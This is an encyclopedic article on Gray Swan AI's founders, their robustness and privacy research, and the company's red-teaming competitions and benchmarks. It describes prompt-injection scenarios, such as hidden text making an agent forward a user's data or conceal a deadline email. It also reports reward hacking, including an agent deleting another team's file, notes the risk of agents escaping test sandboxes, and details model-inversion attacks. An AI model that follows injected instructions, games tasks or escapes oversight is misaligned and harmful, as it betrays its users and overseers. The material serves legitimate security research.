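# Matt Fredrikson, Zico Kolter and Andy Zou: the founders of Gray Swan AI, their research and their roles

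## Gray Swan AI and the posts its founders hold

Gray Swan AI is a Pittsburgh company that looks for security failures in AI models and sells protection against them. Matt Fredrikson, Zico Kolter and Andy Zou founded it in 2024. Fredrikson and Kolter are on the faculty of Carnegie Mellon University, where they supervised Zou's doctoral work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta use the company's platform, and other businesses buy its software to guard the AI systems they run.

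Before founding Gray Swan AI, Matt Fredrikson, Zico Kolter and Andy Zou all studied how machine learning systems behave when someone is trying to make them fail.

### Attacks, guarantees and how to count them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. In the textbook case, an attacker works out which tiny changes to a photograph's pixels push the model's output furthest towards a wrong label, and applies them. The model then labels a school bus an ostrich, although a person still sees a school bus.

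Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that such changes, up to a stated size, will not alter the model's output. If *f* is the model and *x* is the input, a certificate of radius ε proves that *f*(*x* + δ) = *f*(*x*) for every change δ no larger than ε. Ordinary testing can only show that the attacks somebody tried did not work. A certificate covers every attack within the radius, including ones nobody has thought of yet, but guarantees nothing about larger changes.

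Language models brought new kinds of attack, including jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as help with making a weapon, and a jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what it would otherwise refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim rather than the attacker. The attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and an AI agent (a model that can use tools such as a browser or a mailbox) reads them while working for the user. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) gives the example of hidden text that gets an agent to forward the user's data to an attacker.

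Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Red teamers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that succeed. Even when this rate is low, an attacker who keeps trying can still break a model. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of working, independently of the others, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

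### The company, its products and its money

Gray Swan came directly out of university research. All three founders co-wrote a July 2023 paper on an automated way to jailbreak language models, and the company followed a year later. The founding year and the founders' names appear in a software directory's entry, *gray swan ai*, which is a poor source because it mixes up two of the company's products. The date fits the company's own count of its public competitions, which starts in September 2024.

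The company presents a much longer research record as its own. The oldest entry in the list of papers in Gray Swan's *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field* is a 2018 paper by Eric Wong and Kolter on provable defences against adversarial examples. Some other entries, such as a 2019 benchmark by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, have none of the three founders as authors, so the list is a loose guide to the founders' own work.

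Gray Swan has two main products, Shade and Cygnal, and runs Arena, a competition in which people from anywhere attack AI models for prize money. Shade is an automated red teamer that attacks a model or agent before release and as developers change their code. Cygnal monitors models and agents already in use and blocks behaviour that breaks rules the customer has set. According to Link (2026), in the company's funding announcement of 28 May 2026, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, attacks from Arena serve as training data for the models inside Shade and Cygnal, and Arena had more than 15,000 participants. By 1 December, the figure on Gray Swan's page *Research-First AI Security*, which also carries the leadership list, was over 23,000.

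Reflection Team's report on Beam shows most clearly what a customer gets. Reflection, which develops models that anyone can download, commissioned Gray Swan to test Beam before its release in 2026. Gray Swan wrote scenarios covering biology, chemistry, cyberattacks, influence operations and general harmful content, and added a separate test of indirect prompt injection. Shade made up to 200 attempts on each harmful-request scenario, and either a language model with a marking scheme or a fixed program graded each attempt. The report gives two results: the attack success rate, and a break rate that counts a scenario as broken if even one attempt worked. Fewer than half of the biology and chemistry scenarios broke. In the other areas, single attempts rarely worked, but Shade still broke most scenarios. Gray Swan had trained the attacker for the injection test against Anthropic's Claude models,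 so comparisons between Beam and other models on that test need care.

Link counts over 20 customers, split between the leading AI developers and large businesses. Link also counts 11 recent system cards (the reports developers publish on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests) that cite Gray Swan. The funding announced in May was a $40 million Series A, a company's first large round of venture funding. Wing Venture Capital and Madrona led the round, joined by Obvious Ventures, Snowflake Ventures, Hudson River Trading, Samsung Next and Magarac Venture Partners, an earlier investor. Snowflake, a data company, is also a business partner and has built Gray Swan's live protection into its platform. The money is for sales, closer work with AI developers and hiring.

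The company's boldest claim about its founders is in the same announcement. Link writes that before the industry had a name for threats such as prompt injection and jailbreaks, the founders were publishing "the research that proved they were inevitable". This claim can be checked against the three founders' careers.

### Who holds which post

*Gray Swan Appoints Rob Jenks as Chief Strategy Officer* (Link, 2026), a release of 8 January 2026, lists Fredrikson as chief executive and co-founder. He has the same title in the May funding announcement and on the leadership page as of 1 December 2026.

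Those same three sources list Kolter as Chief Scientist and co-founder, but he and Carnegie Mellon give his title as Chief Technical Advisor. None of them explains the difference. He may have changed roles, or an older biography may be out of date. In both versions, he is a co-founder with a technical post and Fredrikson runs the company.

Zou's post is less clear. The author's note to his article of 9 April 2025, *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (Zou, 2025), describes him as "cofounder and CTO" (chief technology officer) and as a doctoral student of Kolter and Fredrikson. He was still presenting the company's results later that year in *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025), a talk whose page is dated 1 December. In March 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) listed him among the Gray Swan authors,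 with further affiliations to Carnegie Mellon and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group.

After that, the company's announcements about itself no longer mention Zou. In May 2026, Link named only Fredrikson and Kolter when writing about the founders. On its leadership page of 1 December, Gray Swan listed those two with Chief Strategy Officer Rob Jenks and Chief Product Officer Spencer Whitman, but not Zou.

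Neither Zou nor the company appears to have publicly stated his present role. This does not show that he has left. A leadership page normally covers current executives, so it would not list a co-founder who does research without an executive title. Funding announcements also tend to feature the people they quote, and this one quotes Fredrikson and Kolter. The documents show that Zou co-founded the company, was its chief technology officer in April 2025 and was publishing under its name in March 2026.

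### Two public competitions

All three founders co-wrote the papers on two large Arena competitions. The first ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, published later that year, reports its results. The organisers built 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools, rules for the agent to follow and a harmful goal for the attacker. In one, the agent is a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients, and the attacker has to get someone else's information from them. Twenty-two models from eight developers powered the agents, and participants did not know which model they were attacking.

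Almost 2,000 people competed for prizes totalling $171,800. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, sponsored the contest along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Automated judges gave a quick first verdict, and participants could appeal to human experts. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, over 60,000 of which got an agent to break its rules. Every model showed every type of harmful behaviour at least once.

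*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports an average success rate of 27.1% for indirect attacks, 5.7% for direct attacks and 12.7% for the two combined. Dividing the number of successes by the number of attempts gives about 3.4%, probably because the paper defines its rate over user sessions rather than single attempts. Success rates from different tests can't be compared without first checking how each rate is defined.

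The organisers then selected 4,700 of the attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With a single attack per behaviour, models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of behaviours. Within 10 to 100 attacks, the rate for most models was close to 100%. The attacks had already worked on some model, so these rates apply to an attacker with a supply of proven attacks, not a typical one. Bigger and more capable models were not reliably harder to break.

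The second competition was smaller and dealt only with indirect prompt injection. It was also stricter, because to score, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply to the user. In one scenario, an assistant is sorting email, and the attack has to make it mark a message about a critical contract deadline as read and then omit that message from its summary to the user. The 41 scenarios covered general tool use, coding and operating a computer through its screen. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model graded the reply. Most scenarios used both checks.

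Dziemian and colleagues report 464 participants, about 272,000 attempts and 8,648 successes against 13 models. Success rates ran from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Attacks that had beaten Opus worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, but none of the selected attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

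The competition did not establish whether more capable models are safer. Across the 13 models, the correlation between a science test score and the attack success rate was −0.31, which is weak and, with so few models, not statistically significant. Models with similar test scores had very different attack success rates, and Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods matter more than capability.

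These percentages don't estimate how often such attacks succeed in ordinary use. Participants in the second competition could read the whole conversation up to the point where their text would go in, see which tools the agent had been using, and knew the exact action they had to trigger. A real attacker would have to discover or guess most of that. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on what an attacker can do in a single turn.

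I would put some weight on the words "single turn".

The competition did not test attackers who adapt over several exchanges, and they might do better. Requiring attacks to be concealed also lowers the success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in roughly 16% of cases, but nearly half of those attacks failed the check on the reply, so its official rate is about half that. Effort was uneven, and a few skilled participants account for a large share of the successes. The ranking of models is probably more informative than any single percentage, though the paper's authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whose models were ranked.

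### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

By early December 2026, Gray Swan had held 19 of these contests, tested 147 models and paid out over $1 million in prizes, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety test results launched on 1 December. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Some benchmarks measure how well a model's safeguards hold up when someone wants help with chemical or biological weapons, and others measure how agents behave during ordinary work. Arena supplies attacks for the tests, and Gray Swan's researchers write the benchmarks and run new models on them.

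The result that drew the most attention was on reward hacking, which is when an agent cheats to complete a task. The test, described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), used 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each variant. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using. Each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so small differences among the lowest rates mean little, but the gap between the lowest and highest rates is far too large to be explained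 by them.

The injection benchmark instead measures the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks gets through. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst at 94.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon best at 2.3%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. If the 15 attacks were independent, 94.3% would correspond to about 17% per attack. That is still a bad result, but 17% is the figure to compare with the earlier competition's 0.5% to 8.5%, and only roughly, because the attacks and scenarios differ.

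Gray Swan funds the public tests and keeps editorial control over the results, InternetUA reports. Faisal adds that the company has a written policy on conflicts of interest and sells private evaluations to AI developers. OpenAI, whose models took the first four places on reward hacking, uses Gray Swan's platform, and Kolter sits on OpenAI's board. These ties are not evidence of bias in the scores, and Google's models came first on prompt injection. But outsiders can't fully rerun the tests to check, because Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in the training data of the models it tests. It does publish the data behind its charts.

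## Matt Fredrikson: from privacy attacks on models to chief executive

Matt Fredrikson earned a bachelor's degree at Duquesne University in 2007 and a doctorate in computer science at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 2015, according to *Dr. Matt Fredrikson* on ScholarLink, a site that collects academic profiles. By October 2015 he was publishing research at Carnegie Mellon. He became known for model inversion, which uses a trained model's outputs to infer private facts about the people it describes.

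ScholarLink lists Fredrikson as an associate professor with a "courtesy appointment" at Carnegie Mellon, a term that usually means a secondary affiliation with a department. It is unclear from the entry whether he still holds a full-time post there while running Gray Swan, or how much of a professor's job he still does.

### Working back from a warfarin dose

Warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, is hard to dose because the right amount can differ tenfold between patients. Too little can lead to a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Variants of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, explain part of the difference, so medical researchers have built models that predict a patient's dose from genes, age, height, weight and medical history. They often publish the model but keep the patient records private. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues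 asked whether an attacker could use such a model to work out a patient's genes.

Their attacker has the model, the patient's stable dose (the one doctors settle on after blood tests) and some background facts, such as age and race. The attacker also knows how common each trait is and how large the model's errors tend to be, statistics that researchers often publish.

A patient has one of three VKORC1 genotypes, G/G, A/G or A/A. The attacker completes the patient's record with each one in turn, runs the model and compares the predicted dose with the real one. The score for a genotype is the probability of an error that size, multiplied by how common the genotype is. If other facts are missing too, the attacker tries every possible value for them and adds up the scores. The score for genotype *t* is Σ π(*y*, *f*(*x*)) · ∏ *p*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ). The sum runs over every record *x* that has genotype *t*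 and matches the known facts, π is the probability of the real dose *y* given the predicted dose *f*(*x*), and each *p*ᵢ is the population frequency of one trait.

Base rates can change which genotype scores highest. In an invented example, a patient takes 20 mg a week, and the model predicts 40 mg for G/G, 30 mg for A/G and 21 mg for A/A, with a typical error of 10 mg. A/A fits the dose best, but if 40% of people have A/G and only 20% have A/A, A/G scores higher, by about 49% to 40%.

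Fredrikson and colleagues tested the attack with records from an international warfarin consortium, using 2,644 patients to build the model and setting aside 853. The attack guessed the VKORC1 combination correctly for up to 58% of patients, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common one. A model trained on the original records specifically to predict VKORC1 did only about 5 percentage points better than the attack. The attack gained nothing on CYP2C9, because always guessing the most common variant was already right 75% of the time and the purpose-built model couldn't beat that either.

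They then tried to stop the attack with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no one person's record can affect the result much. Changing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most *e*^ε, where ε is a number chosen in advance. That limit is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 148 when ε is 5, so a smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. With ε at 1 or below, the attack on a noisy regression model did only slightly better than guessing. At 5 the attack worked again, and near 20 the noise made little difference.

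The noise also made the predicted doses worse, so Fredrikson and colleagues simulated a 90-day clinical trial to estimate the effect on patients. One group started on the standard fixed dose, a second on a dose from the ordinary genetic model and a third on a dose from a noisy one. Simulated doctors then adjusted everyone's dose after regular blood tests. With ε at 5 or below, the noisy models raised the risk of death and other serious harm by up to 26% compared with the fixed dose. They improved on the fixed dose only with ε at 20 or above, where they gave little privacy.

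"We couldn't strike a balance," Fredrikson said in the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery's *Researchers Search for New Ways to Balance Big Data and Privacy*. The result applies to the two noise-adding methods he and his colleagues tested, and a better method might do less harm. Their work won a best paper award at the USENIX Security Symposium.

### Survey answers and faces

The warfarin attack tries every possible value of the missing fact, which is feasible for three genotypes but not for the 10,304 pixels of a face. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) describes how to avoid this exhaustive search by using the confidence scores that many commercial services return with each prediction.

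Their first targets were two decision trees, which are flowcharts of questions that end in a prediction, on BigML, a site where people share trained models. One tree was trained on a survey about how Americans like their steak, which also asked whether people had ever cheated on a partner. The other was trained on a survey about marital happiness, which asked about watching pornographic films. BigML showed how many respondents had followed each path through a tree. An attacker who knows a person's other answers can try "yes" and then "no" for the sensitive question, see which paths fit, and use the counts to decide which answer is more likely.

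In both surveys, every "yes" the attacker inferred with those counts was correct, but the attack found few of the people who had answered "yes". It found 21% of them in the steak survey (about 12 of 57) and 0.7% in the marriage survey (around 20 of some 3,000). The older attack, which did not use the counts, was wrong about 60% of the time when it inferred a "yes" in the marriage survey.

One of the accuracy figures for the marriage survey looks wrong. Fredrikson and colleagues report 80.3% accuracy for the new attack and 82.0% for always guessing "no". An attack that never wrongly guesses "yes" must be at least as accurate as always guessing "no".

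The face experiment used 40 people, with seven training photographs of each. The attacker knows a person's name, starts from a blank image, and repeatedly makes the pixel changes that would most increase the model's confidence that the image shows that person. Against the simplest of three neural networks, this took 1.4 seconds. The researchers showed the results to paid online workers, who had to pick the person from five photographs or answer that none matched. For the simplest network, the workers were right about 75% of the time, and the most skilled were right close to 95% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Images from the two more complex networks were blurrier, and workers did worse with them, though still at least twice as well as chance.

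These attacks used full access to the network. An attacker who can only send queries has to estimate the effect of each pixel separately, which took about a minute for the simplest network but would have taken 50 to 80 days for the others.

Simple defences worked against these attacks. When the researchers rounded the confidence scores to the nearest 0.05, the query-only attack no longer produced a recognisable face. For the steak survey, putting the sensitive question at the top of the tree gave the most accurate predictions and left the attacker only 1% better than guessing. Fredrikson and colleagues called these findings preliminary because they had not tested attackers who adapt to the defences.

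### McSherry's objection

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, challenged this kind of result in a 2016 blog post, *Statistical inference considered harmful*, arguing that an attacker may be relying on a true fact about people in general. VKORC1 affects how much warfarin a patient needs. Someone who learned this from one group of patients could use it to guess the genes of a patient who had never been in any study. Refusing to take part would not have protected that patient, so it is odd to say that the model leaked the patient's data. Similarly, a study linking smoking to cancer lets an insurer draw conclusions about every smoker, including those who weren't in the study.

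On this view, differential privacy did not fail in the warfarin study, even though the attack still worked. It is meant to hide whether one person's record was used, not to hide biology. Fredrikson and his co-authors had acknowledged in 2014 that it is not explicitly meant to protect facts such as a genotype.

In *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Reza Shokri and colleagues also argue that the warfarin attack need not involve a privacy breach, and that inversion doesn't recover any particular training record. When they tried it on a network that sorts pictures into ten kinds of object, it did not reproduce any training picture. Faces are a special case because all the training pictures under one label show the same person, so even an average of them can be recognisable.

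The objection is strong, but the experiments contain some evidence of a real leak. The warfarin attack was about 3 percentage points more accurate for patients whose records were used to train the model than for patients held back, and repeated tests with different splits of the data confirmed a gap. In the survey experiments, the attack was much less precise for people outside the training data.

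### Measuring what training gives away

In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017), Fredrikson and three co-authors turned that comparison into a definition. They measure an attacker's advantage as the success rate on people in the training data minus the rate on people from the general population, so a pattern that holds for everyone adds nothing to it. A shorter version of the paper appeared at a conference in 2018.

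The warfarin attack beat guessing by 22 points, but by this measure only about 3 of those points depended on a patient's record having been in the training data. Yeom and colleagues also explain when an attack works better on participants than on other people. If a gene hardly affects the predicted dose, the attacker learns nothing about anyone. If it affects the dose very strongly, the attacker guesses right for both groups. The extra risk to participants is greatest somewhere in between, and it exists only if the model fits their data better than other people's.

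This accepts McSherry's main point but keeps a narrower claim, that training can expose participants more than other people and that researchers can measure by how much. Under the definition, inferring a patient's genes from a published model that works equally well on everybody is not a leak, but whether it wrongs the patient remains open.

The same paper studies membership inference, in which an attacker tries to learn whether a person's record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive, because if everyone in a dataset has a certain disease, being in it reveals a diagnosis. In the formal test, a coin flip decides whether the attacker gets a record from the training data or a fresh one from the population, and the attacker has to say which. The attacker's advantage is the rate of correctly recognising training records minus the rate of mistaking fresh ones for them. It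 is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attacker.

Yeom and colleagues analysed a simple attack that guesses whether a record was in a model's training data. The attacker looks at the model's loss on the record, which measures how wrong the prediction is, and answers "not in the training data" with probability equal to the loss divided by its largest possible value. Yeom and colleagues proved that the attack's advantage equals the generalisation gap divided by that same largest value. The generalisation gap is the average loss on new data minus the average loss on training data, so it is large when a model has overfitted, meaning that it has learned its training data too closely.

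For example, take a model with an average loss of 0.1 on its training data and 0.3 on new data, where the loss is bounded by 1. The attacker answers "in the training data" for 90% of training records and 70% of new ones. The advantage is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, which equals (0.3 − 0.1) / 1. In the coin-flip test, this attacker is right 60% of the time.

A similar one-query attack worked on image networks. Half of the records in the test came from the training data, so an attacker who always answered "in the training data" would be right 50% of the time. When the attack gave that answer for handwritten digits, it was right 50.5% of the time. On a harder set of pictures in 100 categories, it was right 87.4% of the time. The attack by Shokri and colleagues exceeded 99% on the harder set, but it requires the attacker to train hundreds of imitation models first.

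Overfitting is enough to give an attacker an advantage, but a model can leak information about its training data without it, so a small generalisation gap doesn't prove that a model is private. Yeom and colleagues show that a dishonest supplier of training software could plant secret test inputs that reveal who was in the training data, while the model performs normally on everything else. The image networks they built this way lost very little accuracy.

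Differential privacy provably limits any attacker's advantage to *e*^ε − 1. That limit is about 0.11 when ε is 0.1, but when ε is 1 it is about 1.7, which has no effect because an advantage can't exceed 1.

### Where the research stands

Later inversion attacks targeted more complex models than the simple ones of 2014 and 2015. Jia, in *The Secret Revealer*, describes earlier attempts on neural networks as unconvincing and presents an attack that inverts deep networks with high success rates. By 2026, inversion also appeared in general guides for businesses. TDWI's *What Is Inference Privacy* (2026) warns that an attacker who can query a medical model might reconstruct records resembling its training examples, though not exact copies. It also reassures readers that good machine learning practice supports privacy. This is true of overfitting, but the planted inputs that Yeom and colleagues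 built are an exception.

Researchers disagree more about membership inference, which has become the standard way to measure how much a model leaks. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) set out the conditions under which such an attack is a real threat and checked representative attacks against them in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*. They conclude that the threat is weak under realistic conditions, and that developers who rely on these attacks to measure leakage may add stronger defences than they need and make their models worse. The simulated warfarin patients are an example of the harm that too much noise can do.

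The US standards agency NIST, however, treats a successful membership inference attack as a breach of confidentiality, as *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2023) notes. The two positions are compatible, because NIST's position is about what follows if an attack succeeds, while Jebreel and colleagues ask how often one would succeed and matter in practice. Their question is probably more useful to a hospital deciding whether to release a model, but the answer depends on the model and on what an attacker already has.

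### Networks that come with a guarantee

Fredrikson has also worked on certified robustness. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), he, Klas Leino and Zifan Wang built the certificate into the network. Their method uses a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes. If the top label leads the runner-up by 2 points, and the lead can shrink by at most 4 points per unit of change in the input, no change smaller than 0.5 can alter the answer. Training rewards leads large enough to certify. Randomized smoothing, a method Kolter helped develop, instead needs many noisy copies of each input and gives a guarantee that holds only with high probability.

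Lipschitz bounds tend to become too loose to be useful as networks get deeper. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023), Fredrikson, Zou and three co-authors redesigned a standard building block of image networks to keep the bound tight. This let them certify networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Earlier work of this kind had been limited to small images.

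### From chatbots to agents

As chief executive, Fredrikson talks mostly about agents. He told Kahn (2026), in the *Fortune* article *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that when Arena opened in September 2024, most AI products were chatbots and the models were bad at following their own rules. Contestants often broke Chinese developers' open models within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled contestants could usually break them within about a day.

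Developers have since made their models much harder to break, and companies now deploy agents. It takes more technical skill to plant an attack where an agent will find it, such as on a scam website or in a forum image, than to talk a chatbot into a forbidden answer. Fredrikson said fewer people are both able and willing to plant such attacks. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who happened to be good at tricking models.

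Arena's membership has not fallen, according to Kahn, who bases this on the number of people in its chat channel. But that number doesn't measure how many of them can break an agent. Fredrikson said the community would "definitely" be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep people involved.

Gray Swan relaunched Arena on 20 October 2026 with IPI Black, a contest on indirect prompt injection. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored its $300,000 in prizes, and new scenarios came out weekly until 2 November. The public site offers only models with their safeguards on. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI developers, where vetted testers sign confidentiality agreements and the models sometimes have their safeguards off.

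A capable agent might also break out of the simulated environment and put the testers' own systems at risk. Fredrikson told Kahn that the company attacks these environments itself to check that they are secure, and watches for signs that an agent has escaped through an unknown software flaw. A person has to direct each agent in a contest, and Gray Swan bans anyone who ignores an agent that is misbehaving.

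To find more testers, the new Arena has beginners' challenges that stay open between contests, and it offers certificates that people can show to employers. The best testers can join Gray Swan's work for customers. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate, even one from a non-technical field, could become "pretty competent" without years of experience.

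## Zico Kolter: provable robustness, Carnegie Mellon and OpenAI's safety committee

Zico Kolter is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and chairs the committee that can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. Like Fredrikson, he has worked on certified robustness, and two papers he co-wrote in 2018 and 2019 became standard references in that field.

Kolter started studying AI as a first-year student at Georgetown University in the early 2000s. He told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, that researchers then preferred the term "machine learning" because AI had a reputation for promising too much. He finished a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 2010 and was a postdoctoral fellow at MIT for the next two years, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Zico Kolter*. The Org's *Jeremy Kolter*, a directory entry under his first name, lists him as joining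 Carnegie Mellon in August 2012 and becoming an associate professor in July 2018.

Kolter has headed the Machine Learning Department in Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science since July 2024. The latest dated source that describes him as department head is O'Brien's November 2025 interview. Kolter's undated website also lists the position.

He was also chief data scientist at C3.ai, which sells AI software to businesses. According to an older biography, L4DC's *Zico Kolter*, he was chief scientist of AI research at the Bosch Center for AI while he was an assistant professor, and Bosch paid for much of his group's research. His website now lists him as a "Chief Expert" at Bosch. In September 2025 he joined the board of the chipmaker Qualcomm (2025), where he sits on the Governance Committee.

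Qualcomm credits Kolter with "the first methods for robust deep learning", and SCAI's *Zico KOLTER* (2025), a conference biography, makes a similar claim about guaranteed robustness. "Among the first" would be safer, since Matthias Hein and Maksym Andriushchenko published formal guarantees for small networks in 2017. Kolter's group has also built networks with a layer that solves an optimisation problem, which can make the output obey fixed constraints.

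### Enclosing every possible output

Suppose an attacker may change every pixel of an image by up to ε. The network's output layer produces a slightly different set of scores for each altered image, and together these sets form a region. If the correct label has the highest score everywhere in that region, no attack of that size can work. But the region has a complicated shape, and checking it exactly takes too long for all but small networks.

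In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2018), Eric Wong and Kolter check a larger, simpler region that contains the real one. The larger region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. This makes its worst point much easier to find.

The complicated shape comes from the network's ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Suppose a unit's input *z* can be anywhere from −1 to 3. Wong and Kolter replace the graph of its true output, a line that bends at zero, with a triangle that allows any output that is at least 0, at least *z* and at most 3(*z* + 1)/4. When *z* is 0, the true output is 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 0.75. For an input between a negative *l* and a positive *u*, the upper edge is *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*).

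Relaxing every such unit this way turns the check into a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem. Solving it finds the point where the correct label's lead over a rival label is smallest. If this smallest lead is positive for every rival, the image is certified. If the check fails, there may be a real attack, or the worst point may lie in the extra space that the triangles added.

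Solving a linear programme for every image and every rival would be too slow for training. Wong and Kolter used a related problem, called the dual, in which any valid solution gives a safe lower limit on the lead. Computing a good solution took about as much work as a backward pass through the network, a step already used in ordinary training. This let them train the network in a way that strengthened its certificates.

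Their best-known result was on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They proved that no attack changing each pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could raise the network's error on the test images above 5.8%. The network was less accurate on unaltered digits, with an error of 1.8% compared with 1.1% for a normally trained network. The networks were small and the images were easy to classify. The method was hard to use on large networks because the extra space tends to build up from layer to layer.

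### A majority vote over noisy copies

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Kolter describe a method that works with any classifier, without examining the network's internals. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Because the noise is much larger than an attacker's small change, that change can only slightly affect how many copies get each label.

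The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let *p*ₐ be the probability of the winning label on a noisy copy and *p*ᵦ the probability of the runner-up. The vote provably cannot change for any alteration smaller than

*R* = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*ₐ) − Φ⁻¹(*p*ᵦ)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 1.28 for 0.9 and about −1.28 for 0.1. With σ = 0.5, *p*ₐ = 0.9 and *p*ᵦ = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

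The proof considers the classifier that would be easiest to fool, given those two probabilities. This classifier divides the space of images with flat boundaries at right angles to the attacker's change. A change of size *d* lowers its score for the winner by *d*/σ standard deviations and raises the runner-up's by the same amount. In the example, a change of 0.64 is 1.28 standard deviations, which brings both labels to exactly 50%. The guarantee is also tight, meaning that no one can prove a larger radius from the two probabilities alone. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues had earlier derived a weaker guarantee for noisy classification from differential privacy, the technique Fredrikson tested on the warfarin models.

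Nobody can compute the two probabilities exactly for a large network, so Cohen and his co-authors estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. They chose the margins of error so that a certificate would be wrong at most 0.1% of the time. Sampling also limits the radius they can certify to about 3.8σ, even if all 100,000 copies get the same label. More noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to recognise.

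On ImageNet, the method certified 49% of test images as correctly classified for any change smaller than 0.5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Spread evenly over a typical ImageNet picture, a change of 0.5 moves each colour value by about a third of one step on the usual 256-step scale, which is too small for a person to see. Lécuyer and colleagues had already certified a network on ImageNet, but with their weaker guarantee.

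### Why chatbots have no such certificate

Both guarantees need a measure of how far an attacker can move from the original input, and a fixed right answer, but jailbreaks have neither. An attacker can write a long story, switch languages or spread a request over several messages, and there may be no harmless original to measure a distance from. A safe reply can also take many forms, and people disagree about which replies are harmful. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the shift to language models has made the field's problems both less clearly defined and harder to solve. They note that progress had been slow even in defending against small changes to images.

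Researchers can still certify narrower properties. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) does this for attacks that add text to the end of a harmful request. The system deletes the last word-piece, then the last two, and so on up to a limit, and runs a safety filter on every shortened version. If the added text is within the limit, one of those versions is the original request, so the filter has the same chance of catching it as it would without the attack. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks that rewrite the request, and it is only as good as the filter.

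Most defences in use come with no guarantee, and their test results can be badly misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Kolter moved towards research on attacks against language models and co-wrote the founders' 2023 jailbreak paper.

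### The OpenAI committee

Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. The Bradford Era (2024) reported that he was the board's only AI researcher at the time, and expected his arrival to address complaints that OpenAI's new safety committee consisted mainly of its own staff. OpenAI said the committee made recommendations on safety and security, and its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman left the committee in September, and Kolter became its chair.

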